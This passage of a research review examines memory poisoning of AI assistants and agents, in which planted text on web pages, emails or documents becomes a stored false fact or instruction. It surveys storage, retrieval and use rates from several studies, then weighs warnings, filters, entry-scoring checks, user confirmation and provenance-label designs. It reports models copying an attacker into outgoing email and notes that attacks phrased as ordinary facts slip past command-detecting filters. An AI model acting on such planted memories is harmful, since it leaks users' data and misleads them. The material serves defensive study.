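Systems that search by similarity of meaning were less selective. They always return a fixed number of entries, even if none is relevant. When they returned 15 entries from a store of 40 to 60, they included the false conversation memories for 34 to 44 per cent of unrelated requests. Returning only five cut this to 3 to 6 per cent. Returning fewer entries didn't help with agent-action memories, which came back at least 98 per cent of the time whatever the request. The researchers think this is because such memories resemble agent requests in general.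 If a product puts every memory into every prompt, as the researchers say ChatGPT does, the retrieval stage gives no protection.

Yang and colleagues found that memory systems that stored the planted instruction about equally often differed widely in how often they returned it in later tasks. A-MEM, which keeps each session as a note and returns much of its text, returned the instruction in 90 per cent of later tasks. Graphiti, which also keeps the text of each session but returns only short facts about how people and things are related, returned it in 33 per cent. In one banking example, Graphiti's store contained the instruction word for word, but the facts returned to the agent did not include it, so a user who inspected the store would find a planted instruction that was unlikely to affect the agent.

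In runs of up to 60 tasks, the planted instruction affected fewer tasks over time in four of the five systems. It continued to affect about 15 per cent of tasks in Letta, which supplies a core section of its memory to every session, whatever the request.

The instruction could also spread to new memory entries. If an agent retrieved it and acted on it, the software wrote up that session too, and the new entry contained the instruction. In all five systems, agents on some later tasks retrieved both the original entry and one created this way. A user who deletes the original may therefore leave copies behind.

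### How often the assistant acts on it

In Pulipaka and colleagues' agent tests with related requests, the results tables show that the system retrieved stored memories in 94 to 98 per cent of cases. The agents used what they had retrieved in 60 per cent of cases for Claude and up to 89 per cent for Gemini. With unrelated requests, the agents used the memory in 6 to 17 per cent of cases. The paper's abstract correctly gives 60 to 89 per cent as the rate at which retrieved memories led to the attacker's intended action, but the introduction mistakenly gives that range as the retrieval rate.

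In conversation, the use rates for related requests ranged from 42 to 85 per cent. These rates count any detectable influence on the answer, so some of the effects were slight, but most were not. Across all 200 conversations, the false memory influenced GPT-5.4 in 21 per cent, and strongly in 16 per cent. For DeepSeek, the figures were 45.5 and 38 per cent.

The models often treated an invented health condition, religious practice or money problem as a real limit on what they could suggest, as an assistant should if the memory were true. The researchers conclude that a false entry works best when it resembles useful background, because the model can follow it and still appear to help the user.

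Pulipaka and colleagues also found that instructions to leak data were among the hardest to get into memory. But once these instructions were retrieved, agents acted on them more often than on any other kind of agent-action memory. Even Claude did so in 44 per cent of tests, counting related and unrelated requests together. Models seem to accept such an instruction less readily from a document than from their own notes, which makes sense if they treat memory as established context.

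Claude's 60 per cent use rate includes many memories that it would hardly ever have stored from a document. To have enough memories for the later tests, the researchers asked each model directly to save the false entries, and if a model refused, they used another model's version. Even when asked directly, Claude saved only 56.5 per cent of the agent-action entries.

Leong's results show how easily a test can miss this stage. In the final session, the user asked only for a draft of a status email. Seven of the 29 versions sent a copy to the attacker in at least nine runs out of ten, and 11 more did so less often. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did in 40 runs each, although the attacker's address was usually in their memory. But these three models sent almost no email to anyone, so their results don't show that they would leave the attacker off an email they did send.

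The earlier zeros came from a request that gave the models no reason to send anything. Leong then supplied the content of the email and asked the agent to send it. GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in 20 runs out of 20, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 and Haiku 4.5 in 6. This follow-up changed two things at once, and Leong designed it after seeing the first results.

The wording of the memory also seems to matter. In the follow-up, GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku 4.5 had sometimes stored the rule plainly and sometimes with a warning or a note to verify it. They leaked the email in 11 of the 17 runs where the stored rule was plain, and in none of the other 23, where the entry was more careful or didn't contain the address. The models chose the wording themselves, so this correlation doesn't prove that adding a caution would have stopped the leak.

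### The whole sequence

Pulipaka and colleagues also measured the attack from start to finish. When the later request was related, the attack succeeded in 41.0 to 73.9 per cent of conversation tests and 3.0 to 66.0 per cent of agent tests, depending on the model. With unrelated requests, it succeeded in at most 1 per cent of conversation tests and 5 per cent of agent tests.

Multiplying the separate rates only roughly predicts the success rate in the full test. For Claude's agent actions, the rates were 6.5 per cent stored, 94 per cent retrieved and 60 per cent used, which gives just under 4 per cent, close to the bottom of the measured range. For GPT-5.4 the same calculation gives 79 per cent, but the highest success rate for any model in the full test was 66 per cent. An assistant may word memories less effectively when it writes them while reading a document than when it saves them on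 request.

On MPBench, Dash and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 50.46 per cent, which is the midpoint between the storage rates for OpenClaw and Hermes. They also report an average retrieval success rate of 41.05 per cent, the midpoint between 17.40 per cent for OpenClaw and 64.70 per cent for Hermes. The retrieval success rate measures how often a stored entry changed the agent's behaviour in a later session, so it combines retrieval and use.

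The averages are not representative of either agent. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging the results gives a full success rate of about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for Hermes. A plain false fact, the type of attack closest to the claim about the ferry agency, would fully succeed about once in 200 attempts on OpenClaw and more than once in four on Hermes.

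Yang and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary later tasks, which they hadn't picked to match the planted instruction. Text they hadn't tuned affected between 8 per cent (Graphiti) and 21 per cent (A-MEM) of these tasks. These rates are lower than Pulipaka and colleagues' results for related requests, probably in large part because many of the tasks gave the agent little reason to follow the instruction.

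They also counted the runs in which the instruction affected at least one later task. These made up 46 per cent of runs with A-MEM and 17 per cent with Letta. Across all Letta runs, the instruction affected 15 per cent of later tasks. So most Letta runs were unaffected, but in the runs where the instruction affected any later tasks, it affected most of them.

### What the figures mean for real products

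These rates all assume that the user has already opened the attacker's material. The experiments don't measure how often that happens, so the rates don't estimate how often an ordinary person's assistant gets poisoned.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested reconstructions of the assistants, using system prompts rebuilt mainly from leaked copies. They shortened Claude's prompt to about a tenth of its length to save money, which made little difference in a check on 50 documents. They found no memory-writing tool in the leaked Gemini prompts, so they supplied a simple one. Their Gemini results therefore apply to Google's model with a substitute memory tool, and are weaker evidence about the Gemini app.

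The researchers also tried some attacks on the real websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22. These figures don't show how often attacks succeed in general, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the simulation. Successes in the simulation usually carried over to the products, which is evidence that the set-up was realistic. The test covered only whether the assistants stored the memory, not what they did later.

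Dash and colleagues' tests may have been harder for the attacker than real use, because emails, Slack messages and web pages arrived in a labelled block that the agent had instructions to treat as untrusted. Leong's tests were easier in one respect, since the agent searched only three documents, two of which the attacker had written, and the user had asked it to save what it found.

Faults in a test can also make models look safe. In an early version of Leong's experiment, 21 models leaked nothing in 210 runs because the malicious document wasn't in the collection they searched. A later version had a bug that threw away the planted rule before it reached memory. GPT-5.1 leaked the email in none of ten runs with the bug, and in all ten runs after Leong fixed it.

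Tuning the attack texts, by contrast, raises the success rates. Tests with tuned texts show what a determined attacker could achieve, but the 31 companies in Microsoft's study were not making that much effort. Leong cites *Trojan Hippo*, a 2026 study by Das and colleagues, which reported success rates of 85 to 100 per cent on two models with attacks that adapted to them. The same attacks, used on GPT-5 without further tuning, succeeded 70 per cent of the time with one kind of memory and 35 per cent with another.

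Most tests also began with little or nothing in memory, while a regular user's assistant may have months of notes. Existing memories hardly affect whether a false entry is stored. Pulipaka and colleagues gave half their assistants some genuine memories beforehand and mostly saw small differences. Existing memories matter much more for retrieval, where a false entry has to compete with real ones. When Yang and colleagues filled each memory with around 50 earlier conversations before planting the instruction, it affected no later tasks in Letta and at most 5.3 per cent in the other systems. Every system had a lower rate than in the same test without the earlier conversations.

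This is probably the most reassuring result in any of these studies, but a low rate per task can add up over many tasks. For Memora, which had the 5.3 per cent rate, the instruction still affected at least one later task in 45 per cent of runs. One affected task is enough to do harm if it is a bank transfer.

Figures for MINJA, another well-known attack, don't belong with these because the attacker talks to the agent as a user instead of leaving text for it to read. Dong and colleagues published the attack in 2025, and Leong classes it as working through queries alone. The attacker can affect another person's assistant only if the two users share a memory. Pulipaka and colleagues left MINJA out of their comparison because it needs several turns of conversation. It threatens a company whose customers all use one agent with one memory, but it is little guide to the risk for a private assistant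 reading a web page.

The results from Pulipaka and colleagues still matter, even though vendors have released newer models than the GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 they tested. Newer versions are not always more resistant. In Leong's tests, GPT-5 leaked the email in one run out of ten, GPT-5.1 in all ten, and GPT-5.2 in five. The three versions of GPT-5.6 leaked nothing when asked for a draft, but when Leong asked one of them to send the email, it leaked.

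## Do filters, trained caution and user confirmation stop it?

Each of these defences stops some attacks, and in tests a few have cut the storage rate on particular models to nearly zero. But they all depend on a model or a person recognising that something is wrong, so they work best on planted text that reads like a command and much less well on a false claim that reads like an ordinary fact.

### Training and instructing the model

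Developers train models to give some sources more weight than others. Typically, the developer gives the model examples in which a source such as a web page contradicts the user, and rewards it for following the user. If the training works, the model won't follow an instruction on the travel page to remember the agency, because the woman never gave that instruction.

The best evidence that training can help comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely stored false memories meant to change an agent's actions. Pulipaka and colleagues found that it stayed comparatively resistant to these even in more permissive setups modelled on other assistants, and they suggest safety training may be the reason. However, Claude stored most of the false memories aimed at conversation, such as invented preferences.

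Ranking sources also helps only when they conflict. The claim that the agency is official doesn't contradict anything the woman said, so a model could rank its sources perfectly and still save that claim.

Developers can also add caution through the system prompt, without retraining the model. Pulipaka and colleagues tried four ways of doing this. The first was a plain warning not to form memories from instructions in outside content. The second was a warning improved by a program called GEPA, which repeatedly rewrote and tested it. The third marked outside content as untrusted and added a strict reminder not to form memories from it. The fourth combined these marks with the plain warning.

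The table shows the percentage of false conversation memories that each model stored. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the original attack and the second is for a version the researchers tuned against that defence.

| Model | No defence | Plain warning | Optimised warning | Marked content | Marks and plain warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
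| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

A plain warning was enough for Gemini and did almost nothing for the GPT models. The optimised warning seemed to work well on Kimi until the researchers tuned the attack against it, when the storage rate rose from 6.2 to 64.6 per cent. (For DeepSeek under the same warning, the paper's text gives 21.8 per cent where its table has 25.2.)

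Still, for every model except DeepSeek, at least one of the four prompts held even the tuned attack to 3 per cent or less. A developer who tests several prompts on its own model may get much better protection from a few extra lines, but can't assume that the same lines will protect another model. The tuned attack sometimes did worse than the original, so a persistent attacker could probably do better than these figures.

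The two warnings didn't stop the models from saving things when users directly asked them to. That is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that assistants would still save useful details without being asked.

Warnings seem to work less well once the false memory is in the store. Leong gave nine open-weight models a system prompt with four security rules, including one against sending email to any address the user hadn't provided in the current session. The models still leaked the email in 77.8 per cent of runs, and the rules failed to protect seven of the nine. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Leong used different models from those in the table and chose ones that always stored the planted instruction. But the result fits the earlier finding that models give more weight to their own notes than to a document.

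### Filters that look for commands

A filter is a separate program or model that checks text and blocks or removes anything suspicious. Dash and colleagues tested four filters built to catch prompt injection. They tested all four as released, then retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning and tested those again. They also ran the filters on harmless texts to count false alarms.

| Filter | All poisoned texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Strong-signal texts caught | Weak-signal texts caught |
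|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.7% | 5.3% | 48.3% | 46.7% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0% | 8.7% | 72.8% | 43.3% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6% | 2.7% | 74.5% | 42.3% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large general-purpose model to look for injections, did best overall, but it missed more than half of the weak-signal texts. Adapting it made it slightly worse. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural and that better training data won't remove it. PIGuard is a partial exception. Retraining raised its detection of weak-signal texts from 18 to 47 per cent, but also made it slightly worse at catching commands and produced many more false alarms.

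Even a low rate of false alarms can be a nuisance when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 documents a company's assistants read are poisoned. At the rates in the table, PromptArmor would catch about seven of the poisoned documents and flag about 100 harmless ones. An employee reviewing these alerts would see roughly 15 false ones for every real one.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found a bigger gap in detection between commands and facts when they ran two of the same filters on poisoned emails and calendar invitations. DataFilter caught none of them. PromptArmor, running on an OpenAI model, caught 85 per cent of the texts containing commands, almost the same as its rate on strong-signal texts in Dash and colleagues' tests, but only 6 per cent of those containing false facts or polite requests.

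The two sets of weak-signal texts probably differed in how suspicious they looked. One of Dash and colleagues' examples contains no command, but it presents an unfamiliar website as the normal place to re-enter network passwords, which a careful model could treat as suspicious.

A filter also has to check the text the agent retrieves. Two of the defences Leong tested examined only the user's request, so they missed the planted text, which arrived when the agent searched a document collection. Two small language models and a classifier built from just 60 examples did examine the text at that point but failed to flag it. Three frontier models flagged the same document, so a stronger model can help, at least with text that contains an instruction.

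Pulipaka and colleagues got better results with detectors for their own attack. Their best document-scanning model scored above 0.96 for locating the planted text. They also trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity while it read. With as few as 125 training documents, these reached an AUROC above 0.95, meaning they ranked a random poisoned document above a random clean one more than 95 per cent of the time. But the attack used the same instruction with every false memory, which gave the detectors a common pattern to find.

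### Why a false fact looks like a true one

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested an attack that contained no instruction at all. The test used Aegis, a memory product from Karunanidhi's own company, and 120 questions about long chat histories. For each question, a model wrote three short exchanges containing the same wrong answer. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the false memory gave the number as 15.

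Aegis checks the format of each new entry, searches it for leaked secrets and known injection patterns, and can have a language model judge it. It blocked none of the 360 false memories, which made up about 1.2 per cent of the store and cut the assistant's accuracy from 85 to 30 per cent. In a separate test, it caught 83.2 per cent of indirect injections and flagged only 1.5 per cent of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words.

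As with the claim about the ferry agency, the wording doesn't show that the entry is false. To reject it, the filter would need access to the user's actual number of playlists, and in that case the assistant wouldn't need the memory. Karunanidhi therefore argues that a better detector wouldn't solve the problem if it still checked only the text.

This seems right for private facts about a user. The accuracy figures are a less reliable guide to ordinary use. The false statements went straight into the store and their wording closely matched the questions, so most stray falsehoods would do less damage.

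Some systems can check a claim against a source outside the text. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a defence for agents that handle patient records, which compares stored answers with the correct ones in a dataset. A traveller's assistant has no such dataset, but it could check the ferry company's website before recording who sells the company's tickets.

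### Checking each memory before storage

A check on the proposed entry can use more information than a check on the document, including the entry's source and the memory's existing contents. Torres and colleagues built such a check, called AM-Sentry, with three levels of strictness. The simplest uses a language model to judge whether the information will be useful later, and saves it if so.

At the middle level, the model gives the entry four scores between 0 and 1: its future usefulness (u), how far the information can be trusted (r), how close it is to being an instruction (t), and how well identified and trusted its origin is (o). The software then calculates:

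U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

U stands for usefulness and V for vulnerability. The software saves the entry only if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

Suppose an email from an unknown sender tells the woman's assistant always to book through the agency. An instruction scores 1 for t and an untrusted email scores 0.2 for o, so V is 0.8 and the software rejects the entry. If the email instead says that the agency is official, t is 0 because this is a statement of fact. V is then 0 whatever the source, and only the usefulness score could keep the claim out. The formula, like the filters, misses attacks phrased as facts. In the tests, which used descriptive texts of this kind, the middle level still admitted at least 70 per cent of attacks when GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the entries.

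The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist that covers possible harm, sensitivity, source, contradictions with existing memories, whether the entry gives orders, whether anyone could verify it, and whether it has a clear future use. The software rejects any entry with a bad score for possible harm, whatever its other scores. A second model then looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first.

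The checklist worked much better. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98 per cent of the attacks. The checklist cut this to an average of 15 per cent on three of the four models, but still let through 77 per cent on the small Llama 3.1 8B. AM-Sentry can also screen memories when the agent retrieves them, dropping those that are irrelevant, give orders, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With both checks, the average attack success rate was below 12 per cent on three models and 20 per cent on Llama.

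In a simulated working week, the agents' answers became only slightly less accurate. Torres and colleagues measured this drop through the agents' answers and tool calls rather than by counting wrongly blocked memories. They also chose the weights in the formulas by intuition and tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence. The optimised warning on Kimi shows how much this last limitation can matter.

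The security company Forcepoint proposes scoring memory entries for risk. An entry gets 30 points if it is worded to shape the assistant's future behaviour, and another 30 if it introduces a company or contact that the organisation hasn't dealt with before. Official documentation counts as a low-risk source and an unknown web page as a high-risk one. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the system would give extra weight to subjects such as bank details, and hold any entry that contradicts an existing one until the user confirms it.

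These rules would at least make the ferry agency look risky, because its name is new. But the real ferry company's name would also be new the first time the woman used it. The check for contradictions would help only if her assistant already knew who sold the tickets. It would also stop many legitimate updates, such as a new address when someone moves house.

Other groups are working on similar checks. *MemSentry* (2026) evaluates each change to memory before saving it, and describes another system, MIVL, that combines signs such as commands, contradictions and unusual timing into one score. OWASP has an open-source filter that screens every read and write, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026). A harmful entry can look innocent on its own, so *A-MemGuard* compares the reasoning that different memories lead to and looks for any that conflicts with the rest. Torres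 and colleagues point out that this doesn't suit a memory made of separate facts, which contain no reasoning to compare.

### What filters cost when nobody is attacking

A developer could stop every attack by blocking every new memory. *MemPoison* (2026) includes this as a control, and the agent's accuracy after legitimate updates was 2.2 per cent. More selective filters reduce accuracy far less, but most studies of them report only how many attacks the filters stopped.

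*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how often defences block harmless messages, using five long conversations that contained no attacks. A filter that looked for typical injection phrases was never triggered. A language model that checked each message before storage blocked 9 of 2,250, or 0.4 per cent.

Another check had the same language model judge each memory as the agent retrieved it, and it dropped 2.2 per cent of them. The agent retrieved ten memories for each question, so 14.9 per cent of questions lost at least one. A reviewer looked at a sample of 50 dropped memories and found no justification for dropping 48 of them. The model had seen only a short extract, without the speaker or the original message, and its prompt warned that some memories might be planted, which probably explains why it dropped harmless ones.

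Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy from any of the filters, although the experiment could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Running all the filters together increased the amount of text the models processed by 4.5 per cent.

These side effects are small, but the tests used ordinary chats without emails or web pages. Real documents contain many legitimate instructions, and some of the filters Dash and colleagues tested flagged around half of the harmless texts. Bhowmik also cites an earlier test in which false alarms from an injection detector cut the share of ordinary tasks a tool-using agent completed from 69 to 41.5 per cent.

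### Notices, confirmation and review

The remaining defences leave the judgement to the user. She can spot a false memory about her playlists more easily than a filter can, because she knows how many she has. But she probably doesn't know who the ferry company's official agent is, because she was reading about ferries to learn that sort of thing.

A notice such as ChatGPT's "Memory updated" appears after the assistant has saved the entry, so it helps only if the user sees it, opens it and recognises the mistake. When the software summarises a session after it ends, as in the Bedrock case, the user may no longer be there to see a notice.

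Asking before saving is safer, because an entry that the user ignores stays out of memory. The software has to show her the exact text and wait for her to answer about that entry. In Rehberger's test, Gemini inferred consent from an answer about something else. Naming the source would also help, since "a travel website claims this agency is official" invites more doubt than the claim alone. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), a study of planted memories in personal agents, counts it against an attack in its grading instructions if the stored entry still attributes the claim to a source.

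No study seems to have measured whether people read an assistant's requests to save memories, or how often they would spot a false one. People who see the same request every day tend to approve it automatically, as most do with cookie banners, so they may not read these requests for long. Even Rehberger, who was looking for this problem, missed some of the memories that Windsurf added during his normal work. Asking only about risky entries would reduce the number of requests, but a filter would have to identify those entries, and it may classify the claim about the agency as harmless.

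A developer could also limit how many memories an assistant saves in one session. This would have reduced the damage when Rehberger planted dozens of entries from one document. It wouldn't stop a single false entry, and a strict limit would make it harder for users to import their memories from another assistant. Dash, Pulipaka, Torres and their colleagues didn't test such a limit.

TechRadar advises users to open the memory settings occasionally and read what is there, while accepting that many never will. This should catch obvious entries, such as an age of 102 or an instruction to send data to a stranger. It is less likely to catch false entries that sound plausible, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary may leave things out. Deleting a false entry may not be enough, because the agents in Yang and colleagues' tests sometimes copied such entries.

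### The case for several layers

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all recommend or use several protections together, because one may catch what another misses. Examples are Google's response to the calendar-invitation study, Microsoft's protections for Copilot and the third level of Amazon's scale for Bedrock customers.

The argument for combining layers is strongest when they fail for different reasons. If two filters each miss 30 per cent of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9 per cent get past both. Torres and colleagues' results partly support this. On Llama, where the checklist let through 77 per cent of attacks, adding the retrieval screen cut the success rate to 20 per cent. The screen made less difference on the other models, where the checklist already worked well.

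Layers that all look for the same signs will make related mistakes. Aegis ran its entries through several stages, and all 360 false statements passed. Another filter for commands would not have helped, but asking the user about her playlists might have.

By late 2026, the memory protections that vendors described for their consumer assistants relied heavily on users to review entries or, with Copilot, sometimes to approve them. Anthropic's default of not storing sensitive subjects instead excludes whole topics, whether or not a claim is true. It should keep an invented drug allergy out of Claude's memory, along with any real ones, but it wouldn't block a false claim about a ferry company's booking agent, because that isn't a sensitive subject.

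## Can the system limit a memory by where its text came from?

Filters check the wording of the travel page, but the software around the model can also record where each piece of text came from. It can keep that record attached when the assistant summarises or stores the text, and limit the actions that anything derived from the text can trigger. The assistant could then remember the claim about the agency, but the software would block any payment to the agency prompted by that claim.

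Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *ClawMMU*, a design for protecting agents' memory, point out that an operating system already decides what a program may do without reading the contents of memory. The hardware attaches permissions to each block of memory and checks them on every access. A check of this kind can hold even when an attacker has fooled the model, because the model doesn't make the decision. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies on the security of AI-assisted programming and found that most defences rely on the model's judgement instead.

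### The minimum rule

The approach comes from computer security research of the 1970s. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) arranged data into ordered security levels and set rules for how it may flow between them. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) applied this kind of ordering to integrity, or how far a system can trust its data. Under Biba's low-water mark policy, anything that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted itself.

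In an assistant, each input gets an integrity label, a mark that records how far the system trusts its source. If the assistant writes a note m from the inputs x₁ to xₙ, the note's level L(m) is the lowest of theirs:

L(m) = min{L(x₁), …, L(xₙ)}

Suppose the system gives the user's statements level 2 and web pages level 0. The woman planning her island trip has said that she gets seasick and wants the shortest crossing. The travel page claims that the agency is the official booking agent. The assistant merges the two into one note, "Book her the shortest crossing through the agency." The note gets the lower of the two levels, 0. The assistant can still read the note when she asks about ferries, but the system won't accept it as a reason to send the agency money.

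The note stays at level 0 however many times it is reworded or summarized. This would fix the problem Li and colleagues found in existing agents, where a sentence from a low-ranked web page could come back from a memory file with a much higher rank.

The rule has a drawback even in this small example. The woman stated her preference herself, but it has dropped to level 0 because the assistant stored it in the same note as the web claim. If the assistant had written two notes, her preference would have stayed at level 2.

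### One label for the session or one for each note

Suppose the assistant reads the travel page and then writes ten notes about the woman's trip, including her dates, her budget and the name of her hotel. The simplest system keeps one trust label for the whole session and lowers it when the assistant reads the page. All ten notes then count as untrusted, although perhaps only the note about the agency drew on the page. The woman might have to confirm her own travel dates before the assistant could use them to book anything.

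A system that labels each note separately might mark only the notes that a web page influenced. But it has to determine what influenced each note, which is hard because a model's output can depend on anything in its prompt. Labeling the whole session avoids this problem by treating everything in it as influenced by the page.

OpenAI's 2025 rule separating connectors from memory was a rough version of the session approach because it effectively treated the whole chat as untrusted.

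*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for an operating system for agents, argues for labelling each note. In its example, a session contains a user's preference, which is trusted and public; a private email, which is trusted and secret; and an excerpt from a web page, which is untrusted and public. A single label for the session has to take the worst value on both scales, untrusted and secret, which is wrong for all three items.

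AgentKernel would divide the conversation into segments by source, pick out candidate memories, and work out which segments support each one. It would then look for the least restrictive label that fits those segments. A memory that rests only on the user's message would keep the user's level, even if the assistant had read a web page after that message.

Zou and colleagues accept that a memory may get a more trusted label than it should if an attacker writes text that blurs the boundary between a trusted and an untrusted segment. This error can't happen with session labels. AgentKernel also limits what each tool can do, regardless of the labels, and Zou and colleagues rely on those limits to contain the damage.

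Even if the system divides the text correctly, a source can influence the notes without supporting any of them. The travel page might lead the assistant to leave out the woman's budget, and no system can label a missing note. Zou and colleagues argue for their architecture but report no tests of it, so it isn't known how often its labels would be wrong or how many useful memories they would save.

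### Control and data within one task

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, track where text came from while an agent carries out a single task. Lin and colleagues describe both as separating control (which tools the agent uses and in what order) from data (the values it passes to those tools). Both systems let untrusted text supply data but restrict its influence on control.

In CaMeL, the agent's plan is a program in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a proposal to adapt the system for companies, explains that CaMeL labels inputs by where they came from and checks individual tool calls as the plan runs. If the woman asks for a ferry ticket, the plan might be to read the travel page, extract the booking agent's name and pay for a ticket. The page can supply a name, but it can't add a step that saves a memory. A policy could also block the payment because the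 payee's name came from a web page.

According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, the restricted language used for CaMeL's plans keeps some features of ordinary Python that make it hard to give strong guarantees about where information flows. The paper recommends a simpler language built for security.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) reports that FIDES applies confidentiality and integrity labels when the agent plans its actions, but doesn't keep them when the model writes something new to memory. Hu and colleagues similarly note that CaMeL checks the values passed to tools only within one execution.

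Persistent memory therefore needs labels that last beyond the task. Suppose the woman's plan legitimately ends by saving useful information. The assistant could store the claim about the agency as data, and if the label is lost when the claim is saved, a later session would have no reason to distrust it.

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) measured the effect of this gap with a stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES that assumed stored memory was clean. Across eight models, it let through 84 per cent of direct attacks and 68 per cent of attacks that disguised where the text came from, the same rates as with no defence. This is a fair demonstration that labels need to last, but it doesn't test how well CaMeL or FIDES protect an agent during a task, which is what they were built to do.

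### ClawMMU and the untrusted model

ClawMMU is designed to keep labels attached to memory between sessions. Each piece of memory has a descriptor that records its owner, the tasks and sessions that may use it, its sources, and its level of authority. Web pages and other tool results get the lowest level, called Evidence, so the model may read them but not act on them. The user's messages get the highest, called Policy. Preferences, such as a favourite airline, fall in between.

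Hu and colleagues apply the minimum rule to anything the assistant derives from these sources, but they make an addition that greatly changes the results. They count the model itself as an input with the lowest authority, because an attacker's text can steer what the model writes. Everything the model writes is therefore Evidence, even in a session with no web page. Only the owner can raise its authority, by approving the memory directly or by giving an approval in advance. (Security researchers call this endorsement.)

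ClawMMU doesn't need to know what influenced a note before setting its level. All ten notes start as Evidence, whether or not they drew on the travel page. This is stricter than a session label, which wouldn't restrict notes from a clean session. If the model had noted the woman's peanut allergy, that note would be Evidence too. The assistant could use it to suggest a restaurant, but might need her approval before entering it on a booking form.

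How often the woman would have to approve something depends on the check before each action. For every tool, ClawMMU needs a reviewed list of the values the tool takes, such as the payee and amount of a payment. The list marks which values need a trusted source and which may come from anywhere, and ClawMMU refuses any call that uses a value the list doesn't cover. If the payee's name came from the travel page or the model made it up, the payment needs her approval. If she typed the ferry company's name herself, the payment can go ahead even though the model has read the page.

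Standing permissions, such as permission to pay the rent every month, have a stricter rule. They apply only if no untrusted content has entered the context in which the model proposes the payment. This is much like going back to a session label. An assistant that had just read the travel page would have to ask before paying the rent, even if the page had nothing to do with rent.

Hu and colleagues haven't built ClawMMU yet, so there are no test results. They plan to measure how many attacks succeed, how long the checks take and how often the owner has to approve an action.

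### Signed records in MemLineage

Ouyang and Hou built and tested MemLineage, which records the history of each memory. Every entry carries the digital signature of whoever wrote it, such as the user, the agent or a tool, and a list of the earlier entries it came from. The signature proves who wrote the entry and that nobody has changed it since. The signature alone isn't enough, because if the assistant summarises the travel page, the summary carries the assistant's valid signature.

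MemLineage therefore also works out a trust level from the entry's sources. Its scale runs from 0 for trusted sources to 3 for outside ones, so a higher number means more risk. The level T of a new entry c depends on its parents, the entries p that were in the context when the agent wrote it:

T(c) = max{T(p) : w(p, c) > τ}

Here w(p, c) is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how much p influenced c. MemLineage ignores parents whose estimated influence is below the threshold τ. Otherwise, taking the maximum is the same as applying the minimum rule, because the scale is reversed.

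A system can estimate how much each parent influenced a memory in three ways. The simplest gives every parent a weight of 1, which is cautious but marks many memories unnecessarily. Another uses a second model to judge how much each parent contributed. The third measures the model's attention to each parent while writing, which is possible only if the developer has access to the model's internals.

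With estimated weights, the system can lose track of a source over time. Suppose the judge gives the travel page a weight of 0.9 in the first summary. Each later summary is made from the one before it, and each new link gets 0.7 times the weight of the previous link. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, so MemLineage ignores it if the threshold is 0.3. That leaves the fifth summary with no parent that counts, and by default MemLineage treats such an entry as trusted.

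Before a sensitive action, such as a payment or an outgoing email, MemLineage checks which memories justify it. Developers can specify which kinds of source may supply each important value. If a value comes from the wrong kind of source, MemLineage can block the action or ask the user. It can also remove the untrusted text and have the agent try again, or replace the value with one from a trusted source.

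### How well MemLineage worked

Ouyang and Hou's main test used a scripted agent, so it checked the mechanism without measuring how real models behave. MemLineage blocked all three kinds of memory attack, while signatures alone blocked one. Every parent had a weight of 1, so the test didn't depend on a judge's estimates.

They also tested real models on a two-session task, in which the agent summarised an outside document and recalled the summary later. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials, and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. Neither did so with MemLineage, but the samples are small, and these zero results are consistent with true rates as high as 16 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.2 never attempted the action, even without a defence.

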